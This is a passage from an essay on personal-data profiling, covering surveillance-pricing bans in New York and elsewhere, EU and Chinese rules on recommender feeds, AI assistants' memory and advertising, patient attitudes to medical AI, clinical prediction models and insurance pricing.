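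They concede that the internet also makes it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find each other, and that isolation can be welcome when someone wants to explore an idea without an audience. Shoppers' experience with prices supports both sides. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation which found that the price of one television in Target's app differed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was in the store or in its car park. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that hotel sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix for the same rooms in New York. According to NYC Food Policy's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, a study of the grocery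 platform Instacart found that some users paid as much as 23% more than others for the same item from the same shop at the same time.

In each case, somebody had to set up the comparison deliberately, which few people do while shopping. A comparison alone also can't show that personal data caused the difference, since a company may be testing prices at random. Still, "surveillance pricing" has become a familiar term, though hardly any shopper could prove it had happened to her. Fragmentation seems to make people slower to name a harm without stopping them from naming it.

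### Privacy, exploitation and manipulation

Critics usually describe the harm to customers as a loss of privacy, exploitation or manipulation. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) test all three charges against companies that use AI to analyse people's data and target them to influence what they do. They find each charge stronger as a complaint about the social structures this practice creates than as an individual user's complaint.

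Benn and Lazar start by asking whether people have a right to control data about themselves. A record of what a woman clicked on is about her, but it is also about the website, which helped to produce it, so both have some claim to it. They also see nothing wrong in merely drawing a well-founded inference from data that one rightly has. Acting on the inference may be wrong, but that is a separate matter. This directly challenges the consent reading, on which nobody may make predictions about a person without asking her first.

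Individual consent does little to protect people's privacy. Benn and Lazar point out that a company may be able to train a model on data from as few as a fifth of its users. If many users share everything and one woman shares only what she can't avoid, such as details of her browser and her internet address, the company can still use the model to infer sensitive facts about her. She gives up some convenience and gains almost no privacy. She could stay off the internet, but most people need it for work, so Benn and Lazar conclude that clicking "agree" isn't meaningful consent. Societies have to decide together how companies may use such data.

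They do think individuals have one strong complaint. Cutting off a little of your hair while you slept would be wrong, even if it were for a good cause and you never noticed, because it is your body. They believe people have similar authority over whether others observe them, and that companies make it increasingly hard to avoid observation by combining records from phones, doorbells and televisions. Uber staff had a display called "God View" that showed the location of everyone using the service. The threat to this authority comes from a market that rewards companies for recording everything, not from one person's clicks on one website.

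On exploitation, Benn and Lazar consider an art collector who buys a masterpiece for next to nothing from an owner who doesn't know its value. Technology companies' collection of data resembles this, but one person's data are nearly worthless on their own, so a closer comparison is a priceless jigsaw whose pieces belong to millions of people, with many duplicates. The buyer has to collect a full set and pay to assemble it, and giving each owner free email in return doesn't seem exploitative. But users as a group make the results possible, while companies keep most of the money and nearly all the power to decide how to use them.

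The jigsaw is a good analogy for the data that train a model, but a poor one for the data used to set personalised prices. To charge a particular student £50 for the course, the company needs data about her, and in the first version of the example those data are worth £30 to the company because they cost her £30. Her complaint doesn't depend on what happens to users as a group. Benn and Lazar mainly discuss adverts and free services, where companies make money in other ways.

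On one definition, manipulation undermines someone's power to decide, for example by exploiting her emotions or cognitive biases. It need not be secret. Online adverts can manipulate someone by tailoring the message to her, which often works only because she doesn't know that other people are hearing a different pitch for the same product. But most targeting consists of choosing which product to show, and ordinary advertising exploits people's weaknesses too. Behavioural adverts also have little effect on any one person. If an advert raises the chance that someone buys a blender from 1% to 1.1%, it barely affects her freedom, though it sells 10,000 more blenders when 10 million people see it.

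Benn and Lazar hold that manipulation is more serious when it succeeds more often and when it leaves the victim with a worse choice. On this view, some individuals can have strong complaints, such as a gambler who reliably returns on payday when offered a free bet. Overall, though, they think the real problem is that a few companies hold power nobody has authorised.

The philosopher John Danaher takes a more moderate view. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), he considers the objections that handing mental work to software is dehumanising, weakens our minds and takes away our autonomy. He finds legitimate concerns but no decisive objection. Later, in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, he argues that government by algorithm can free people as well as enslave them, and that we notice this only if we use a broad enough idea of freedom. A flight-search site, for example, frees a traveller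 from reading 400 timetables but may also use her search history to work out how badly she needs to travel.

Benn and Lazar could accept this, because they agree that people would be lost on the internet without software to guide them. They would add that the traveller has no say in which of the two the site does. Danaher's view therefore supports limits on particular uses of a profile more than it supports leaving companies alone.

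### Bans on surveillance pricing

American legislators have concentrated on prices. On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44–5 to ban personalised pricing. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), the bill covers any price set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. The ban would apply in shops as well as online, and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Smalley reports that the bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty programmes, buy-one-get-one-free deals and offers for students or veterans. Some regulated activities are also exempt. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill, but it was still awaiting his signature on 4 December.

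New York State's legislature had passed a similar bill, the One Fair Price Act, in June. It would stop businesses from using data such as purchase history, income, location or inferred household size to set individual prices (WSGR Data Advisor, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act. She had not signed it by 1 December, when the state's main business lobby was still asking for a veto (Bolt, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*, 2026).

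Other places moved faster but mostly covered less. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes a law that covers data from shop sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring as well as browsing. Seattle's council voted seven to two to ban surveillance pricing by grocery retailers, according to KIRO 7's *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data* (2026), and the mayor signed the ban by early October. The ban also requires shops to post their prices and make them equally available (Wixey, 2026, *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'*). Maryland and Connecticut passed their laws earlier in the year. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, quotes a policy analyst at the consumer organisation Consumer Reports who thinks New York State's bill improves on both laws.

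| Place | Position in early December 2026 | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, Connecticut | Law | Prices based on personal data, with weaker rules than New York State's bill, in the view of Consumer Reports' analyst |
| New Jersey | Law; the governor signed it on 23 July | Groceries |
| Seattle | Law; the mayor had signed it by 5 October | Groceries |
| New York State | Bill awaiting the governor | Most businesses, online and in shops, with some exceptions |
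| New York City | Bill awaiting the mayor | Most businesses, online and in shops, with some exceptions |

Legislators acted on limited evidence about how common personalised pricing is. Smalley notes that people widely suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of it, while many companies deny it. The New York council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If true, this is hard to defend on any theory, since the app would be using a passenger's momentary weakness, which she never meant to disclose and which has nothing to do with the cost of the ride.

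#### Discounts

The main dispute in New York has been about discounts. The Business Council argues that the state bill's wording would stop companies from giving certain discounts to particular customers. Attorney General Letitia James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this reading, according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). Uber, whose food-delivery service lets restaurants offer discounts based on people's searches and past orders, told Kim that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers. City Council Speaker Julie Menin said the ban wouldn't affect discounts.

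Lawmakers can't easily decide whether to exempt discounts from limits on personalised prices, because a discount for some people is a higher price for everyone else. Suppose a shop charges £10 for coffee beans and sends a £2 coupon to customers whose data suggest that they are about to switch to a rival, while its loyal customers pay full price. The shop could get the same result by charging £8 and adding £2 for anyone it judged to be loyal. People would be much angrier about the surcharge, even though everyone would pay the same amount as before. A law that exempted every discount would let shops raise their list prices and send coupons to nearly everybody, but a law that exempted none would end discounted student tickets.

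The exemptions in both New York bills suggest a sensible place to draw the line. A student discount sorts people into groups, but its terms are published, so anyone can check whether they qualify, and anyone can join a loyalty programme. A coupon based on a hidden estimate of loyalty has neither published terms nor open membership, and customers who don't get one never learn that it existed. This distinction is close to Jorgensen's requirement, in criminal law, that people should know what counts against them and be able to change it. By this standard, Menin's assurance seems right about open discounts but doubtful about the restaurant offers that Uber described, unless restaurants can explain to diners who gets them and why.

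#### Banning or disclosing

New York State requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains that companies can face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and that the law survived the National Retail Federation's claim that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. Since 2022, EU consumer law has also required online traders to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

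If a customer doesn't want a shop to judge her by her data, a disclosure mainly gives her the chance to leave. That helps only if she can reach a shop that charges everyone the same price. The disclosure also doesn't show her what other people pay, so it does little about the isolation that worries Milano and Prunkl. Legislators could fix this by requiring the shop to display its standard price, or the range of prices it charged that week, beside hers. Customers who pay more would then at least know it, and those who pay less would keep their lower prices.

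A ban protects her even if she never reads a notice, and it protects people who lack the time to shop around. But anyone who would have been offered a lower price loses it, like the 50 people who could afford the course only at £20. A ban seems worthwhile for groceries, because everybody has to buy food and people on low incomes can still get group discounts. It seems less worthwhile for products that many people couldn't afford if everyone were charged the same price.

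She might prefer a right to opt out and pay the standard price, but the company would set that price. If the course provider set it at £60 and gave a personal discount to everybody who shared their data, opting out would mean paying more than they did. The same tactic would weaken a ban that exempted discounts for people who agree to profiling.

Whichever rule legislators choose, someone has to detect violations. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* that New Jersey lets individuals sue. The New York State legislature removed a similar right before it passed its bill, and in *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) the American Economic Liberties Project asks the governor to restore it. A right to sue helps customers who have lawyers and evidence, but someone who sees only her own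 price rarely has evidence. Regulators can demand it, and in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

Fines can make up for weak detection if they are large enough. A shop that overcharges 10,000 customers by $2 each gains $20,000. If New York City proved only 100 of those violations and imposed the maximum fine of $1,000 for each, the shop would owe $100,000.

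The FTC also issued a draft policy on surveillance pricing in August 2026. A month later the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the commission in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* to go beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving consumers control over how their data affects prices. A federal rule would matter most to shoppers in states that have no law on the practice.

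These bans leave companies free to use profiles in other ways. A grocer that may not charge a new parent more for a packet of nappies can still use her profile to put the most expensive brand at the top of her screen. New York State's bill also allows dynamic pricing, in which prices change automatically with demand or the time of day, as long as the company discloses it and doesn't use customers' personal data. Someone who objects to profiling can reasonably accept this, because a taxi fare that rises for everybody at midnight isn't based on a judgement about any passenger.

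### Feeds and adverts

European law gives people more control over what companies show them than over what companies charge them. Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. A user might see the newest posts from accounts she follows, or whatever is popular in her country. The law doesn't forbid the profiled version or require platforms to make the alternative the default.

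An unprofiled feed is of little use if people can't find it or keep it. If they have to choose it again every time they open an app, they will eventually stop. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct and lasting way to choose an unprofiled feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled one.

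Even when an opt-out lasts, only a minority may use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, only about a quarter of the American X users had already switched from the default feed to the chronological one, which suggests that opt-outs are most useful to people who already care about the issue. Switching ranking off also didn't reverse its effects on users' opinions, so some people may need an opt-out before they realise they want one.

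Benn and Lazar suspect that technology companies like this kind of remedy because it leaves each user negotiating alone. This is a fair criticism of relying only on options, but options can work alongside general rules. The Digital Services Act also bans some advertising whatever the user chooses. Online platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at people they know with reasonable certainty to be children, or use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, to target adverts at anyone. A platform in the EU therefore shouldn't use an inference that a woman is pregnant to show her adverts for prams. A shop that sells its own goods on its own website isn't an online platform under the Act, so Target's coupons would raise different legal questions.

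China has gone further in letting people change their profiles. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to offer either recommendations that don't depend on personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Services must also let users choose or delete the tags the algorithm uses to describe them. Under this rule, the man whom Google had labelled as female because he crochets could delete the label and keep the crochet patterns. The rules also forbid companies from using people's preferences and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, though the reach of this ban depends largely on how "unreasonably" is interpreted.

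Tags suit the open-options reading better than an on-off switch because a user can remove the one thing she has outgrown without giving up everything useful. But deleting a tag can't change much if the system also relies on unnamed patterns of clicks, as Wachter observed of modern profiles. The service may also restore a deleted tag quickly. If a man deletes "football" and then watches one match, the tag may be back within a day. Requiring companies to respect a deletion for, say, a year would give him more room to change than the deletion alone, and he could still undo the deletion earlier.

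The European Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 on practices including addictive design, unfair personalisation and misleading prices, and planned to present a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. Such proposals usually take years to become binding, so the present rules on feeds and prices will apply for some time.

### Assistants

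Most controls over the profiles that assistants build of their users have so far come from the AI companies themselves. Claude, for example, lets users edit its memory, and Gemini lets them choose which apps to connect. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary or incognito chats, which let people ask about something without adding it to their profile.

These controls are better than anything a shop offers in that a user can read much of the profile, and correct it, in plain sentences, for example by telling the assistant that she has divorced. She can also ask the assistant to set the profile aside for one question, which is roughly what the last-word reading requires.

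Most people won't check what an assistant remembers about them. ChatGPT saved nearly all of the memories in Dash and colleagues' sample without an explicit request, so a user who never opens the memory page has decided very little of what is on it. Jarin and colleagues found that a user who does open it may see only part of her profile. Companies could deal with this by having assistants ask before they act on a remembered detail. An assistant about to rank hawker centres last because a user dislikes cramped seating could tell her so and ask whether she wants to see them anyway. Asking in every answer would be exhausting, so it makes most sense where a remembered detail removes a whole kind of option.

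Defaults matter more for sensitive subjects. Claude remembers details such as a user's health only if the user opts in. This protects people who never look at their settings, but a user with diabetes may wrongly assume that the assistant will remember her condition when she asks for a recipe. Asking users once, when they first mention a condition, would probably suit most people better than silently saving it or leaving it out.

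Advertising makes the profile more worrying, because it gives the company a reason to use what it knows about a user for someone else's benefit. OpenAI's most valuable safeguard may be keeping adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers. If a shop's page shows a mother an expensive pram, she knows the shop wants to sell it, but if her assistant recommends the pram in reply to a question about her baby, she is likely to take it as advice. Someone paying for the answer could exploit that trust much more effectively than an ordinary advertiser, so Benn and Lazar's finding that behavioural adverts are weak would be little comfort.

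A ChatGPT user can switch off personalised adverts, but this doesn't switch off the memory, and she may lose something she likes if she deletes a memory. Companies could make these choices easier by using what people tell an assistant for advertising only if they separately agree. The EU's AI Act sets a lower minimum standard. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pushes payday loans on someone who has just described her debts might break this rule, but one that nudges her towards a more expensive hotel almost certainly wouldn't.

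Assistants may also affect the prices people pay. An assistant that checks a hotel's price from several places, without revealing who is asking, could do for every customer what the reporter in San Francisco did by hand. But if a user has told the assistant she would pay up to £300 for a room that normally sells for £180, and it passes that on while booking, the hotel learns how much more it could charge her. New York City's ban might stop the hotel from using that information, at least for sales in the city. Elsewhere she would have to rely on the assistant to keep her limit private, as a human agent bargaining for her would.

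## Profiling in health care and health insurance

A patient usually wants her doctor to know a lot about her and to predict what will happen to her, whereas a traveller has good reason to hide from a hotel how much she would pay. The HIV drug abacavir, for example, causes a dangerous allergic reaction in some people. Those people carry a particular gene variant, so doctors test for it before they prescribe the drug. A patient who refused the test because she wanted to be treated as unpredictable could die from the reaction. Only about half of the carriers would have reacted, so the other half go without a drug they could have taken safely. Hardly anyone thinks the test wrongs them, because they can take other drugs instead.

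Health is therefore the hardest case for critics of profiling, since the person with the most to lose often asks for the prediction. But health predictions serve different purposes, and patients have more reason to want some than others.

Grouping patients by risk helps a health service decide who gets attention first. A hospital might estimate which patients are likely to become seriously ill and have a nurse ring them every week. A poor choice of what to predict can give priority to the wrong patients. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, cite a widely used American tool that was racially biased. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The tool predicted what patients would cost, and the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally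 sick white ones.

Predicting how a patient will respond to a treatment helps a doctor decide what to prescribe. This is harder than predicting how the patient will fare, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A model may correctly predict that people with mild symptoms will be well in a month, but if they would recover on any drug or none, the prediction doesn't help the doctor choose.

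Companies can also infer illness from nonmedical data, such as photos on social media. The person may not know about the inference, and it may not lead to any treatment for her.

### The fear of being treated as average

Patients can want a prediction and still distrust a machine that makes it. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered more than 200 students a free assessment of their stress. About 40% signed up if they thought a doctor would do it, and 26% if they thought a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. In another experiment, people were willing to pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable doctor than to switch the other way. When participants chose among providers that differed in price, accuracy and whether they were human, whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy slightly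 less and price much less.

The researchers attributed this reluctance to uniqueness neglect, the belief that an AI is less able than a human to take account of one's own characteristics and circumstances. The reluctance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, and when participants judged care for somebody else, apparently because they thought a standard answer was good enough for other patients.

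The belief that software overlooks a patient's circumstances can have these effects even if it is false. The word "personalised" removed the reluctance, so a clinic could reassure its patients by changing a leaflet without changing the software. Doctors also use simple rules, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may overlook more of someone's circumstances than a program that processes her whole record.

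Patients don't always refuse medical AI. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), a reply to critics, Longoni and colleagues stressed that people weigh their reluctance against other things, such as performance. When the AI had a much better record than the doctor at tasks such as screening for skin cancer, participants on average preferred the AI, but less strongly than they would have preferred a doctor who was better by the same margin.

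Later studies disagree about how far a doctor's involvement reassures people. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports resistance within several racial and ethnic groups, even to an AI that was more accurate than human specialists. A family doctor's promise to explain the AI's advice and make it part of her own decision didn't reduce this resistance. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* summarises work by Reis and colleagues, in which people read identical medical advice. They trusted it less and found it less empathetic if they thought an AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor.

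*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that patients' reactions depend on how the doctor uses AI. In the first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. Some read that the AI highlighted features in images of the eye, and others that it also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, trust was 5.37 in the first group and 5.00 in the second, while uniqueness neglect was 2.93 in the first and 3.24 in the second. A second experiment with 570 people replicated this, but the difference disappeared when the doctor formed her own view of the images before looking at the AI's suggestion.

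These effects are small, and neither experiment clearly showed that suggesting a diagnosis made people less willing to follow the doctor's advice. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone who is losing her sight may care much more about accuracy. Still, having the doctor look first takes a clinic little effort and gives the patient some assurance that a person has considered whether the usual answer fits her. A doctor who has already formed an opinion is also less likely to agree with a mistaken suggestion.

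### Models that failed in the next trial

Some good evidence, at least in psychiatry, supports patients who fear that a model won't fit them. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 participants who had schizophrenia. For each trial they built a model to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 facts recorded at the start, such as symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient got the drug or a placebo.

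They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of remissions and non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests in which it beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients it had learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
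| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after it had learned from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

A model with a score of 0.54 is only slightly better than picking patients at random. If 340 of 1,000 patients go into remission, roughly the share in these trials, a model that is right about 54% of each group would pick out 184 of the 340, along with 304 of the other 660. Of the patients it picked, 38% would go into remission, compared with 34% if the doctor picked at random. At a score of 0.72 the figure would be 57%, which is why a model can look so promising when it has been tested only on the patients used to build it.

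Chekroud and colleagues offer several explanations. "Schizophrenia" covers people at very different stages of illness, and 47% of adults in their first episode went into remission, compared with 24% of the older adults. But the models did hardly any better when the trials were similar. The trials may also have lacked the right data, since they recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances. Finally, a trial's recruitment and treatment procedures are the same for all its patients, so a model trained on one trial can't learn how much they affect outcomes.

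The patients joined the trials between 2004 and 2009, and the researchers used two standard methods, so better data and newer models may improve the predictions. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud said that people had been too enthusiastic about models built on small samples because the models were new. His team suggests developing a model within one large health system and testing it on that system's later patients. Such a model may still fail elsewhere, but the patients it is used on would at least resemble those it was trained on.

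The study is a reason to treat forecasts by both models and psychiatrists as provisional. It didn't compare the models with doctors, so it doesn't justify trusting a psychiatrist's hunch instead. A psychiatrist can prescribe a drug, see the patient a few weeks later and change it if it isn't working, whereas a lender who refuses an applicant learns nothing more about her. A weak model does much less harm if it only suggests which drug to try first than if an insurer uses it to decide which drugs to pay for.

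### Inferring illness from public posts

Ploug proposes a right not to be profiled by AI from public data without explicit consent. The right is meant to protect people from predictions they never asked for. He bases it on the dangers of social control and stigmatisation. For example, an employer who suspects that a woman is depressed could use that suspicion to pressure her, and her colleagues might start to avoid her. Ploug argues that AI profiling exposes people to these dangers more than other uses of their data do, so they need a separate right against it.

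He also argues that the GDPR doesn't give them one. The GDPR restricts the use of health data, except data that people have "manifestly" made public. A woman who posts gloomy photos has made the photos public, but it is much less clear that she has made her depression public. People shouldn't have to depend on how a court decides this.

Holm objects that people may prefer accurate predictions to crude ones. A more serious objection is that a rule requiring explicit consent could stop software from detecting people whom nobody would otherwise help, such as a woman whose posts suggest that she is about to kill herself.

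Facebook and the British charity Samaritans have both tried to detect suicide risk from social media posts. *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* discusses Samaritans Radar, an app launched in 2014 that alerted Twitter users when someone they followed seemed to be struggling. The charity suspended it within two weeks, after critics pointed out that the people it scanned hadn't consented and that bullies could use the alerts to choose when to target someone. Facebook has long used software to find worrying posts, and emergency services sometimes visit the person who wrote them. According to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, there is no public research on how accurate or effective this is.

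Even good software would raise many false alarms. Of 100,000 users, suppose that 100 will attempt suicide in the next month, and that the software flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. More than 98% of its 5,075 alarms would be false. If the platform only shows each flagged user a helpline number, the false alarms do little harm and some of the 80 may call. If it sends the police to their homes, thousands of people get a frightening visit for nothing, and users may stop writing about how they feel.

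The objection therefore justifies a narrow exception to Ploug's right. A platform could offer help that only the user sees, and contact someone else only if she has named that person and agreed in advance, which she might do while she is well. This would still miss some people whom a police visit would have saved. Employers and insurers cannot offer such a rescue, so the right should apply to them in full.

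### Refusing an AI diagnosis

Ploug has also defended a right to refuse AI in medical care, with Søren Holm (not Sune Holm, who criticised the other proposal). Under this right, a patient could insist that a physician make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though it wouldn't cover all equipment that contains AI. Ploug and Søren Holm first argued for it on several grounds, including the physician's role in helping patients work out what they want, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about AI's long-term effects on health care.

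In their 2023 article, Ploug and Holm say that the last ground is the best one. They see refusal as a political right that lets citizens act on their concerns about AI's role in society, as long as those concerns are rational and appeal to reasons that others could accept. This is an odd basis for a patient's right, because a doctor would have to judge whether her patient's political concerns were reasonable, which she doesn't do when someone refuses an operation. It seems simpler to say that patients have authority over their own care and don't need a good reason to use it.

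Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, doubt that this authority extends so far. They discuss large language models (LLMs), the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies and who sees their data, but weaker claims over the tools a doctor uses to think. They compare an LLM to a trainee taking part in an operation, whom patients can reasonably want to know about and may object to. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM may also be helping to write notes, search for research and list possible diagnoses, so the doctor has to ask which of these the patient minds.

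A refusal can also delay other patients' scans. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan with AI and 20 without, and ten patients out of 100 refuse AI, she spends an extra 100 minutes on them, in which she could have read ten other patients' scans with AI. Temsah and colleagues conclude that a hospital does not have an unlimited duty to maintain a parallel service without AI. They want doctors to honour a refusal where this is safe and feasible, and never to punish the patient for it, but also to tell the patient that her case may take longer.

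A right to refuse medical AI is of little use if patients cannot exercise it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes this right depend on a clinically reasonable alternative. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, one respondent wondered what would happen if doctors lost the skill of reading scans themselves. This concern gives hospitals their own reason to accept some refusals, because radiologists who regularly read scans unaided keep the skill they need when the software fails. A fair compromise would be to let patients refuse AI in non-urgent care if they accept a longer wait, which would keep most of the burden off other patients.

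Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in a right to refuse. A patient who refuses avoids the AI's mistakes but does nothing to correct them, and she loses its benefits. As these benefits grow, fewer people will want to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion on an AI's diagnosis. The health service would have to arrange it, and it could come from another, independent AI.

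A second AI is cheaper than a second doctor and could be available in an emergency, but its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Two models trained on the same hospital's records will tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. Chekroud's results suggest asking for a model that has worked well on similar patients, regardless of who built it.

### What prediction does to insurance

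A patient and her doctor usually both benefit from a better forecast of her health, but she and her insurer may not. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each has some chance of needing a £20,000 operation this year. The chance is 5% for 80 of them and 30% for the other 20, who have inherited a heart condition. On average, four people in the first group and six in the second will need the operation, so the insurer expects to pay £200,000. Leaving aside its running costs, it could collect this money in several ways.

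| What the insurer does | Each of the 80 at lower risk pays | Each of the 20 at higher risk pays |
|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone the same | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Charges according to each person's estimated risk | £1,000 | £6,000 |
| Knows exactly who will need the operation | £20,000 for four people, nothing for 76 | £20,000 for six people, nothing for 14 |

The total is the same in every row, but the amount of risk shared differs. In the first row, the group shares the bad luck of both inheriting the condition and needing the operation. In the second, people share only the uncertainty that remains after the insurer has estimated their risk. In the last, each person pays her own bill, so there is no insurance. Insurance works because nobody knows who will need it, so every improvement in prediction reduces how much risk people share unless a rule stops the insurer from using the forecast.

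One insurer can't solve this by charging everyone £2,000, because a rival could offer cover for £1,200 to people whose data suggest low risk. If 60 of the 80 accept, the first insurer expects to pay £140,000 for its remaining 40 customers and has to charge them £3,500 each. The other 20 lower-risk people then have even more reason to leave, and when they do, the price for those who remain rises to £6,000.

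Defenders of individual premiums can reply that the 80 pay £1,000 a year more than their own risk would cost, and that some of them may be poorer than the people they subsidise. That is a reason to fund health care from taxes or to subsidise poor customers, not to charge people for a heart condition they were born with. The reply is stronger for risks that people can control, which insurers often mention when they ask customers to share data from fitness trackers.

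#### Rewards for walking

Like a shop's coupons, a fitness reward raises the price for everyone who doesn't get it. If half of an insurer's 100 customers earn £200 off by walking 8,000 steps a day, and claims stay the same, the insurer has to raise the basic premium from £2,000 to £2,100. Walkers then pay £1,900 after the discount. Some of those paying the full £2,100 will have arthritis or be recovering from an operation, so the reward moves some money from sick people to healthy ones.

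The result changes if the scheme makes people healthier. If it prevents one of the ten operations, the insurer expects to pay £180,000 and can set the basic premium at £1,900, with walkers paying £1,700. Even customers who never walk then pay less than before. So the outcome depends on whether the reward gets people walking or only identifies those who already did. To find out, the insurer would have to offer the reward to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' claims. Comparing walkers' claims with other people's wouldn't work, because walkers were probably healthier to begin with.

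Consent offers little protection here, because withholding data can count against a customer as it can against a loan applicant. Once the healthiest customers have shared their data, the next healthiest have a reason to share theirs too, and so on until nearly everyone does. A woman who keeps her tracker data private could then pay as much as if it had shown she was ill.

Many countries' legislators have decided that health insurers shouldn't price individuals by their health. The American Affordable Care Act prevents insurers from charging individuals or small firms more because someone is ill, though premiums may vary with age, tobacco use, family size and location. The same law lets employers' plans offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage for meeting health goals, and more for giving up tobacco. If a medical condition makes a goal unreasonable for someone, the plan must offer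 them another way to earn the reward. This protects an employee with arthritis if she knows to ask, but she has to tell the plan about her condition.

Life insurers face looser rules than health insurers. In 2018 the American company John Hancock announced that all its new life policies would include a programme that rewards customers for sharing fitness data, though sharing would be optional. Most people can do without life insurance more easily than health care, which is a reason to tolerate more individual pricing of life policies.

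### Assistants that read medical records

People have also begun to give their records to software that neither doctors nor insurers provide. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a section of its assistant to which users can connect fitness apps and, in the United States, their medical records. OpenAI said it would keep these conversations apart from other chats, would not use them to train its main models, and did not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment.

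Such an assistant can explain a blood test in plain words at any hour or notice that two specialists have prescribed drugs that don't mix. But it can also give an old diagnosis too much weight. If a woman whose record mentions depression asks about her headaches, the assistant may suggest stress, as doctors sometimes do, when the cause is her new blood pressure tablets. The assistant could at least tell users when an answer depends heavily on an old diagnosis.

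The rules for these services are weaker than those for clinics. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but it generally stops protecting a record once the patient has sent it to an app she chose. European medical device law covers only tools that their makers market for a medical purpose. *From Bench to Bedside* draws on the legal scholar Ebers to argue that a company can therefore avoid oversight by labelling its product "wellness". Ebers also faults the law for putting duties on the manufacturer while leaving out health professionals and others.

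A better test would be how people use the product. If a company invites users to upload their medical records and millions ask what is wrong with them, a disclaimer that the service isn't for diagnosis doesn't change what it does. Regulators could require such a company to test its answers on realistic questions and publish the results, without making it meet every standard for a pacemaker.

Ploug, Holm and others want to add rights for patients to the EU's rules for high-risk products. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, these would include rights to an explanation, to consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on public data. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter that would add a right to meaningful human contact. It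 also discusses what an assistant should do if a user reveals suicidal thoughts, since health professionals must sometimes report these. As with social media, it seems right for the assistant to urge the user to get help and offer to contact someone, and for users to know before they confide in it whether it will ever alert anybody without asking.

### The clinic and the insurer

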